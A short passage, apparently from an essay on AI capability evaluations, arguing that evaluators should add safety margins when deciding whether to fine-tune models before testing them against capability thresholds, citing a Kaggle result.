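Evaluators could therefore use a generous margin to decide whether training is worth the cost. They can skip training if the original model's score plus the margin is still below the threshold, or if the original model is already clearly above it. For models in between, they should train and then add a smaller margin for improvements beyond their own budget. OpenAI followed similar logic when it left AI research out of its gpt-oss study. But this approach requires an estimate of how much training can improve performance on AI research tasks, and the Kaggle result suggests that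 evaluators shouldn't assume the improvement is small.
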